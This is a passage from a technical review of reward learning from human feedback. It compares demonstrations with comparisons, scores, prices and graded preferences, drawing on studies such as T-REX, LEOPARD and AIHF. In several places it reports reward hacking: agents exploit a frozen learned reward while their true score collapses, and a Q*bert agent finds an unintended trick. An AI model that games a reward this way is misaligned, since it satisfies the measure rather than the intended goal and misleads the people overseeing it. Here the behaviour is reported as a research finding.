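| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

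Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent exploring at random rarely finds any points. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played badly and the imitation loss held the agent back. Phasing out that loss during training raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

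Seaquest shows the limits of ordinal information. The player has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to. One reason was that the researchers had removed the breaks between episodes, so the small penalty for losing mattered less than the extra time to shoot enemies. The other was that the comparisons didn't show how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting.

When contractors replaced the simulated teacher, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10% of pairs, and their goal differed from that of the game designers. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The expert had played for points, so the demonstrations conflicted with the comparisons, and a reward network that learns only from comparisons cannot detect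 this conflict.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the annotator has to stay involved, by freezing the reward network from a successful run and training a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour to which the network wrongly gave high reward. Annotators who compare behaviour during training can mark it down as soon as it becomes common. Demonstrations collected in advance can't provide this correction, because they don't contain the agent's exploits.

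### Cutting ranked demonstrations into comparisons

Imitation limits an agent to the level of its demonstrators. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this limit with T-REX. The method needs a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and even the best can be poor.

The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations, cuts a fragment from each, and labels the fragment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but in most of the Atari experiments the researchers cut them into 6,000 pairs of fragments. They fitted a reward network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained an agent on the learned reward, with no further human input. Some labels are wrong because a good game can contain bad stretches. In Atari,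 results improved when the fragment from the better game started no earlier than the other. This rule avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one, and it favours rewards that grow as the game progresses.

Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 metres. Maximum entropy IRL, with distance as its only feature, learns a reward under which the robot walks 2 metres on average. T-REX learns a reward that ranks 3 metres above 2 and 2 above 1. A reward proportional to distance does this and extrapolates beyond the demonstrations, since it ranks 10 metres above 3. However, a reward that peaks at 3 metres fits the ranking just as well. T-REX therefore depends on the network generalising in the right direction, which the data cannot guarantee.

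In the Atari tests, the demonstrations came from agents at different stages of training. The researchers ranked them by true score in one experiment, and used the majority vote of six paid workers on each pair in another. Each reported score is from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
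| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward predicted the scores of play much better than the demonstrations. It did in five games, but not in Pong, Hero or Q*bert. The very high Q*bert score is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation. The agent had found a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games.

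The method also failed on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The demonstrations travelled up to 55 units, but the resulting agent travelled 7. Because T-REX trains the agent on a frozen reward, nobody can correct the reward when the agent reaches situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

The workers' majority verdicts matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Enduro had the least accurate ranking, and the agent scored zero there. T-REX does not always need a judge. On the simulated robots, the researchers ranked demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. With the weakest demonstrations on the running robot Half Cheetah, the agent trained on this ranking travelled 51 units, compared with 47 for an agent trained on the true ranking and 13 for the best demonstration.

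### One loss for both sources

T-REX learns only from how demonstrations are ranked, so it cannot learn from a single demonstration. A joint loss can learn from individual demonstrations and from comparisons of the agent's behaviour at the same time. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) builds such a loss from adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's. The agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The agent's own behaviour serves as the set of alternatives, so the method avoids the sum that is impossible to compute.

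The discriminator's output can't be used directly to predict comparisons, because it depends on the current agent. Once the agent imitates perfectly, the output is 0.5 for every action, and all trajectories look equally good. The solution is to subtract the agent's part. Let π be the agent's current policy, q the demonstrator's policy, and φ(s, a) the network's estimate of log(π(a | s)/q(a | s)). Then define

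r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − φ(s, a)

If φ is exact, r equals log q(a | s), which no longer depends on the agent. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with β = 1, log q is also the reward in the feasible set given by v = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues.

The total loss is the discriminator's classification loss plus a penalty for each comparison that the reward gets wrong:

L = L_dem + α max(0, R(worse) − R(better))

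R is the sum of r over a trajectory, and α sets the weight of the comparisons. The penalty is zero whenever the two returns are in the right order, so the method uses only ordinal information. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the returns apart even after their order is correct, and Taranovic and colleagues found that this made training unstable.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks with a robot arm. With one demonstration and comparisons from a simulated teacher, the method learned faster than comparisons alone and than two methods that used demonstrations only at the start. Demonstrations alone led to low success rates. The table gives success rates in percent for one task, opening a window, with different amounts of demonstrations and comparisons. The "imperfect" demonstrations came from policies that on average failed the task.

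| Comparisons per 5,000 steps | No demonstrations | 1 expert | 1 imperfect | 9 imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 7 | 28 |
| 1 | 8 | 77 | 75 | 92 |
| 5 | 65 | 85 | 83 | 93 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 95 |

In the second row, one imperfect demonstration alone gave 7% and sparse comparisons alone gave 8%, but together they gave 75%. A plausible explanation is that the demonstration brings the arm near the window, where even a few comparisons can separate useful movements from useless ones. Demonstrations added nothing when there were plenty of comparisons.

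### Ranking demonstrations against the agent's own behaviour

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins express both demonstrations and comparisons as partial orderings of trajectories. Their algorithm, LEOPARD, also accepts negative demonstrations, which show what not to do.

The derivation starts from a standard way of modelling rankings. A person picks the best item by softmax, then the best of the remainder, and so on, so each item is a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it. The same rule works if the ordering leaves some pairs unranked:

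P(ordering | R) = Π_i exp(β R(τ_i)) / (exp(β R(τ_i)) + Σ_{k below i} exp(β R(τ_k)))

The product runs over the trajectories τ_i, and the sum covers only the trajectories below τ_i in the ordering. R(τ) is the return. A trajectory with nothing below it contributes a factor of 1. If the ordering contains just one pair, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

LEOPARD turns each comparison into an ordering of two fragments. It places every positive demonstration above every trajectory the agent has produced, and every negative demonstration below all of them. It can also include a ranking among the demonstrations. The sums now cover only stored trajectories, so the program can compute them.

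In the coffee example, let the hallway route be a positive demonstration, the garden route the agent's attempt and the rug route a negative demonstration. Their returns are 8.1, 6.6 and 5. With β = 1, the hallway's factor is

e^8.1 / (e^8.1 + e^6.6 + e^5) = 0.79

and the garden's is e^6.6 / (e^6.6 + e^5) = 0.83, so the likelihood is 0.66. If stepping on the rug had a reward of 0 instead of −4, the rug route would return 9 and the likelihood would be only 0.02. The ordering therefore favours −4 by a factor of 29.

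Each demonstration needs its own factor in the likelihood. Suppose one demonstration has an estimated return of 10, another has 0, and the agent's trajectory has 5. A simpler model might use only the probability that the person chooses either demonstration over the agent's trajectory. That probability is 0.99, so training would hardly change the reward, even though the second demonstration's estimated return is 5 below the agent's. Under LEOPARD, the second demonstration has a factor of 0.007, so training has to correct the reward. Brown, Ek and Mullins proved that if the negative log-likelihood is below log 2, the reward puts every ranked pair in the right order.

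The assumption that demonstrations are better than anything the agent does becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. The loss then lowers the reward for the agent's best behaviour, and only comparisons can correct this. The same problem made Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the game's best tactic. Similarly, the assumption that the agent is better than the negative demonstrations fails if an early agent is just as bad. This happened in one of LEOPARD's test environments, so the researchers ranked negative demonstrations only below positive ones, not below the agent's behaviour.

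The LEOPARD experiments used two simulated robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a spacecraft landing task and a grid with a cliff, with 16 random seeds for each set-up. All the feedback was simulated. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, or on its negative for bad examples, and the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model that LEOPARD assumes.

When trained on equal shares of comparisons and positive demonstrations, LEOPARD clearly beat both baselines in every environment. On Half Cheetah it reached a reward of 5,650, compared with 1,540 for IRL followed by training on comparisons and 25 for a version of Taranovic and colleagues' method. LEOPARD also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which neither baseline could use.

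The sequential baseline also seems to have been unusually weak. The same IRL method did better in all four environments when trained only on demonstrations, though it had twice as many of them. On Ant, it scored 1,780 with demonstrations alone and −766 in the sequential version. Either the sequential version had too few demonstrations, or training on comparisons damaged what the network had learned from them.

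The next table shows how LEOPARD did with different kinds of feedback. The number after each ± is the standard error.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff | Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
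| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All of these | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No combination was best on every task. Comparisons with positive demonstrations did fairly well on all of them, but never beat positive demonstrations alone by more than one standard error of the difference. Replacing half the positive demonstrations with negative ones improved results on the cliff but made them much worse on both robots. The cliff results also leave out runs with extremely low rewards, including 3 of the 16 with positive demonstrations alone. The experiment therefore supports using LEOPARD when both sources are already available, but is weak evidence for deliberately collecting both.

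### Learning a language model's reward and policy together

Developers usually train language models in stages. They first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good replies to prompts. They then fit a reward model to comparisons, without using the demonstrations. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while penalising departures from the first-stage model.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combined the stages in a method called AIHF (for "alignment with integrated human feedback"). It has two levels. The upper level chooses the reward parameters θ that best explain both sources:

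max_θ w Σ log π_θ(demonstration) + Σ log σ(R_θ(better) − R_θ(worse))

Here σ is the logistic function and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. The lower level defines π_θ as the best policy for that reward:

π_θ = argmax_π E[R_θ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL measures how far the policy π departs from the initial model π₀, and β now denotes the strength of the KL penalty instead of a person's rationality. Changing θ affects the comparison term directly and the demonstration term through the policy that θ produces.

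Optimising one problem inside another is usually expensive, but the gradient of the demonstration term turns out to be simple. Up to a constant, it is

E_demonstrations[∇R_θ] − E_π_θ[∇R_θ]

Each update therefore raises the reward of demonstrated replies and lowers the reward of the model's own, much as in adversarial imitation. The program alternates between improving the policy by reinforcement learning and updating the reward with a demonstration, a reply from the current model and a comparison. It never finds the exact optimal policy, but Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the errors after K rounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

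A small example shows why joint training might help. Suppose two replies are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, while ten comparisons happen to favour the first by 6 to 4. In sequential training, imitation gives even odds, the reward model infers odds of 6 to 4, and reinforcement learning multiplies the two. The model then gives the first reply 60% of the time, as if there had been no demonstrations. Joint training pools the evidence, in which 56 of 110 data points favour the first reply, so the model gives that reply 51% of the time.

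If both sources favour the first reply by 6 to 4, the sequential process multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and gives that reply 69% of the time, compared with 60% for joint training. Joint training is therefore better for reproducing people's choices, while the sequential process suits the aim of giving the better reply as often as possible. This example assumes that demonstrators and judges are equally reliable. If they aren't, simple pooling is wrong because each source needs its own rationality coefficient.

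The first language experiment used a small model with 1 billion parameters as the policy. The demonstrations were 10,000 preferred replies from a comparison dataset, and a separate reward model scored the results. With 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17 and the sequential process 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so AIHF's advantage shrank with more comparisons. Since the demonstrations were winners of earlier comparisons, the two sources differed less than their names suggest.

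A second experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six standard benchmarks. The sequential baseline, an existing public model, averaged 61.7%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, averaged 63.2%. More than half of AIHF's advantage over DPO came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The hardware couldn't run the standard reinforcement learning step, so the researchers replaced it with repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own replies.

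A simpler variant, which adds the demonstrations' log-likelihood to the DPO loss, scored 64.3% with a weight of 0.0001, the smallest the researchers tried, and 63.5% with a weight of 0.01. It would be surprising if such a tiny weight mattered so much, and the researchers report no repeated runs at this size, so part of the difference may be chance.

They also tested the reward models directly by measuring how often each one gave the better of two replies the higher score. The joint reward model averaged 72.6%, and the one trained only on comparisons averaged 71.2%. The joint model scored 7.5 points higher on reasoning questions, the same on safety, and about a point lower in both categories of chat. The demonstrations seem to have mainly added information about reasoning that the comparisons lacked.

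AIHF had a clearer advantage on three simulated robots, where the demonstrations were good but the comparisons covered only poor to mediocre behaviour. The sequential process hardly improved on imitation because its reward model was trained only on the comparisons, whereas AIHF's was also trained on the demonstrations. Collecting comparisons during training, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would have reduced the sequential process's disadvantage.

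### What the experiments hold equal

The sequential methods in the later studies differ from the one that Ibarz and colleagues built, in which the agent kept the demonstrations in memory and imitated them until the end of training. Taranovic and colleagues used demonstrations only to initialise the policy in one baseline, and only to generate initial comparisons in another. LEOPARD's sequential baseline stopped using demonstrations once the comparisons began. These experiments show that discarding demonstrations after the first stage hurts performance, but they do not show that a single loss beats a sequential method that keeps them.

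Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm can affect scores as much as changing the design. When Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from comparisons alone, they mainly changed the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used. With roughly similar numbers of comparisons, the score fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in Beamrider and rose from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro.

This makes it hard to interpret T-REX's comparison with the earlier Atari system. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games both were tested on, with far worse demonstrations and only 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues put the earlier system's total at 3,400 comparisons, but the scores they quote come from runs with 6,800. The systems also used different learning algorithms, and the earlier one trained on four times as many frames. T-REX's results are the best of three runs, while the earlier system's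 are averages.

Few of the studies account for the human effort needed to provide the feedback. For example, LEOPARD's mixtures contain half the comparisons and half the demonstrations used in the single-source tests. The researchers chose the single-source amounts so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with either source alone, which matches the two sources by their usefulness to LEOPARD, not by the human effort they require. In AIHF's experiments, both methods received the same data, so the experiments address how to use an existing dataset, not which data to collect.

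Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the demonstrations for a game took 12 to 84 minutes of play. With demonstrations and automatic labels, the worst game at 3,400 comparisons had a better normalised score than the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Using 3,400 fewer comparisons saves about four and a half hours of labelling, if an expert player is available.

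## Should a person be asked to score or to compare?

In most of these experiments, people spent their labelling time comparing items. They can also score single items, and a score can carry more information than a choice between two. That advantage disappears if people's scores are much noisier than their comparisons or take much longer to give.

### Noise and speed on the same tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to one of two groups. One group gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The other saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number, such as the older person.

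To measure error the same way in both versions, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no true score, so for those tasks "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed. The table uses figures from the extended version of the study, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which revised several of the earlier numbers. The largest change was in the error for scored distances, which fell from 46% to 20%.

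| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
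| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task except taglines. Most of the differences are small, and with a few hundred answers per version, only those for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) pooled the six tasks other than circles and tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons converted from scores follow the same distribution. The test rejected this hypothesis with a p-value of 0.003, which shows that the two formats produce different answers but not which answers are better.

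Workers also finished comparison tasks almost twice as fast as scoring tasks, but they gave half as many answers. Rastogi and colleagues count 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones, which implies that each item appeared in only one pair. A worker who compared ten photographs therefore gave five answers, while one who scored them gave ten. Comparing ages took about 6 seconds per answer, and scoring them took 7. For taglines, comparing took 50 seconds per answer and scoring took 34.

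In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then compared pairs of the same paintings. Each specialist judged one of three categories, with five specialists per category. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair. All five specialists in a category agreed on 42% of direct comparisons, but on only 29% of comparisons inferred from their ratings. The five-point scale may explain part of the gap, because it forces many ties.

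The experts' complete rankings also agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.80 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But each expert made 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings. The comparisons took 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7, so agreement from the ratings was fairly high for the time they took.

The ratings were poorly calibrated across experts. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%, although everyone could consult reference paintings for each level. A comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use a numerical scale.

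### Why converted scores differ from direct comparisons

Scores may contain less information than direct comparisons, even though anyone can work out a comparison from two scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. It would apply here only if people compared two items by scoring each one and subtracting, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't.

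Suppose a worker estimates two people's ages from photographs, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 8 years. The error in the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 11.3 years. If the people are 45 and 40, the estimates put them in the wrong order 33% of the time. A worker who sees both photographs together can look directly for signs that one person is older. If this reduces the standard deviation of the error in the difference to 5 years, the worker gets the order wrong only 16% of the time.

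### How much noise makes scoring better

Shah and colleagues also compared the two formats mathematically. Suppose people give n answers about d items. Scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c, and comparisons depend on the difference in quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The minimax risk is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. If people score each item equally often, the risk per item is

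σ_c² d/n

If they compare each pair equally often, the risk per item lies between

0.0008κ σ² d/n and (5/κ²) σ² d/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is a known limit on how far any quality can be from the average. The formulas hold when n is large. In both formats, the error is proportional to d/n, so the better choice depends on the noise levels and B, but not on the number of items or answers.

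These bounds are too loose to locate the threshold. With B = σ = 1, they show that comparing is more accurate when σ_c is above about 100 and that scoring is more accurate when σ_c is below about 0.004, but they don't settle the cases in between. For items of nearly equal quality, the standard large-sample formula gives comparisons an error of about 0.79σ² d/n, so comparing is more accurate if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c. If people compared two items by silently scoring both and choosing the higher score, σ would be about 1.41σ_c and scoring would be more accurate, as the data processing inequality implies.

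Comparing loses some of its advantage when items differ widely. If two items are 2σ apart, a person picks the better one 98% of the time, and each answer gives only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it would for two nearly equal items. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing between them.

They also tested the formats by combining the answers of five workers at a time. The table shows the average squared error, after rescaling to the range of the true values, and the rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

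| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did in all three tasks, with about half as many answers. Individual workers' scores put two distances in the right order 80% of the time, but the combined scores were almost useless for ranking distances. This is plausibly because workers used very different scales, so averaging mixed their biases into the estimates. The rescaling helped the comparisons because comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the true values.

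### The case for asking how much better

A comparison records both a trivial improvement and a vital one as a single win. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this makes comparisons the wrong data for training language models. Suppose two models differ on three prompts. On the first, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 to the developer. On the other two, model B has better spelling and style, worth 0.2 per prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements are worth 0.4 in total and model A's is worth 100.

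Training can trade a worse fit on some examples for a better fit on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

No algorithm that learns only which answer won each comparison can always select the developer's preferred model. The proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because they would give identical comparisons, the algorithm must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

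Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reached a stronger conclusion for a model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies and can't always tell which one suits a query. For any such model and any training algorithm, there is a reward under which the best achievable policy earns more than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

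In a case based on one of their examples, a quick strategy earns 1, 1 and 0 on three queries, a second strategy earns 0, 0 and 1, and a careful strategy earns 0.9 on each. The careful strategy has the highest total, 2.7, but never comes first. If first place on each query is worth 2 points and second place 1, the quick strategy gets 4 points and the careful one 3. Standard RLHF is equivalent to this scoring rule when the model can't distinguish the queries, so it would choose the quick strategy. The researchers suggest that comparisons therefore discourage habits such as checking one's work, which help on hard problems but look unnecessary on easy ones.

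Both results assume that people compare single answers to the same prompt. If a developer compared two whole models instead, the judgement would still be ordinal, but it would directly settle which model to choose. This resembles using lotteries to measure gaps in reward. However, Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models.

People could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this, and shows that the expected gaps in reward are larger across prompts, which makes the judgements more reliable. If people make no errors, such comparisons can settle whether a better answer to one prompt is worth a worse answer to another only when both answers to one of the prompts rank between the two answers to the other.

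### Do error rates already show how much better?

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover repeated noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, because one can infer the gaps in reward from their error rates. Whitfill and Slocum give three reasons not to rely on this exception.

Real datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, so the error rate for a single pair usually can't be observed directly. A reward model can still estimate it by pooling similar pairs. If a thousand different pairs each differ by one spelling mistake, the share of people who prefer the misspelled version can serve as the error rate.

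A better reason is that the rate at which people pick the worse answer need not reflect how much the choice matters. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the two frequencies are nearly the same, the model assigns similar reward differences to both pairs, even though the medical choice matters far more.

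Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, people would prefer a much worse response too rarely for the error rate to be measured. If a spelling mistake lowers the reward by 0.2 and people miss it 1% of the time, the odds of their preferring dangerous advice, which lowers the reward by 100, are about e^−2,300.

The third reason is that the values people reported, pooled over many pairs, had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This does not refute the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judgements of a given pair. The pooled values also reflect the true gap within each pair, and the distribution of those gaps depends on how the dataset was assembled.

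### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to pick the better of two answers and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. If w is the stated price for moving from answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, the reward model minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

The labeller's price is therefore a noisy measurement of the difference in reward between two answers. The prices don't determine the reward of any single answer, but they put improvements on different prompts on one scale. If the prices are accurate for every prompt and pair of answers, the method provably selects the developer's preferred model.

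Five labellers provided over 25,000 such judgements. They reported informally that naming a price took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one example, a labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures at 6.34. In another, a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

On held-out judgements, a model trained on prices predicted the stated values with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the winners. This shows that the prices contain a learnable signal, but the first model's advantage is unsurprising because it was trained to minimise the same kind of error on judgements from the same people.

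Treating prices as rewards assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeller however much she has already spent, and that she states what she would really pay even though no money changes hands. Exaggeration does no harm if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, but if people exaggerate more for answers about health than for answers about programming, the model learns the wrong trade-offs.

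Labellers also differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation. This works if everyone sees similar prompts. But if one labeller sees medical emergencies and another sees small talk, the division makes improvements in both look equally important. Only one person labelled each training example, so we can't tell from the training data how far two people would differ on the same pair. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

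### Did prices produce better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. In 90% of the 401 trials, training on prices favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for prices and 33% for DPO. The researchers chose this design from several pilots because its early results were promising, so the advantage of prices may be somewhat overstated.

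In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers. A language model with 7 billion parameters learned either from the exact gap in reward between two answers or only from which answer was better. Training on the gaps gave a 50% higher average reward, and 2,000 steps of this training beat 14,000 steps of DPO. This shows the value of perfect cardinal data, but the prices people give are much noisier.

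The third experiment used the human prices. The first four rows of the table show how often the trained model's implied reward ranked the preferred answer higher. The last row shows wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Measure | DPO | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
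| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on prices did better on expensive and substantive differences and worse on style. But both methods were close to chance over all pairs, so neither had learned much. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for departing from the initial model. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the price-weighted figures were 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for training on prices. Whitfill and Slocum report no repeated runs for this experiment. The two methods performed about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

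### Graded comparisons

A graded comparison falls between a plain comparison and a score. The person says whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other. Companies already collect such grades but often discard some of the information. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Meta collected four grades for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons given either of the other two.

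Other developers have built the grades into the Bradley-Terry loss by hand, for example by requiring a larger gap in reward for a higher grade, or by counting a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that such margins and weights don't follow from any model of how people choose a grade. They propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data, using the same kind of formula that Baur and colleagues use for ratings, but with the difference in reward between the two answers in place of the return. Training adjusts the boundaries and the reward model together.

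Grading how much better one answer is than another shows the size of moderate gaps much more efficiently than a plain comparison does. Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. A person then says "much better" 27% of the time when the true gap is 2 and 73% of the time when it is 4. In a plain comparison, the share who prefer the better answer would rise only from 88% to 98%.

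Graded comparisons don't help with very large gaps, because the top grade has no upper boundary. A person would say "much better" over 99% of the time whether the gap was 8 or 100. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* interprets a grade as the share of the population that would prefer the answer, and proves that grades then have statistical benefits over plain comparisons. But under that interpretation, correcting an obvious spelling mistake deserves the top grade, so the grade measures how widely people agree on which answer is better rather than how much the difference matters.

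Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models, each on two datasets with seven grades, and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. Their best variant assumes that the boundaries between grades are the same whichever answer is better. It had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 tests, while one of the three hand-tuned methods came first in 4. The advantage is real but less consistent than the researchers suggest.

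The learned boundaries are more clearly useful for predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out examples, the method predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Adding boundaries to a hand-tuned model after training achieved 16% and 49% at best.

In another test, the method made 35% fewer ranking errors than a plain Bradley-Terry model, and its average error was 87% smaller in reward units. The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the two models may put rewards on different scales. The method penalises large boundaries, which also tends to shrink the rewards, so its errors would look smaller even if they were just as large relative to the spread of rewards.

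Learned boundaries can also correct some kinds of miscalibration. When the researchers shifted every grade by one level, the average benchmark score was between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original grades. But the method learns one set of boundaries for everyone, and the painting experts used their rating scale very differently. Separate boundaries for each person could correct for this, if each person graded enough pairs to estimate them.

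## How can a learner use comparisons and direct evaluations together?

Suppose a learner has a thousand robot trajectories, and people have time to compare many of them but score only fifty. The learner can rank the trajectories using the comparisons, then use the scores to put numbers on that ranking. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, worked out how accurate this combination can be. They studied general prediction problems, such as estimating a flat's price from its description, so their results do not involve actions or policies.

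### Scoring a few items and ranking the rest

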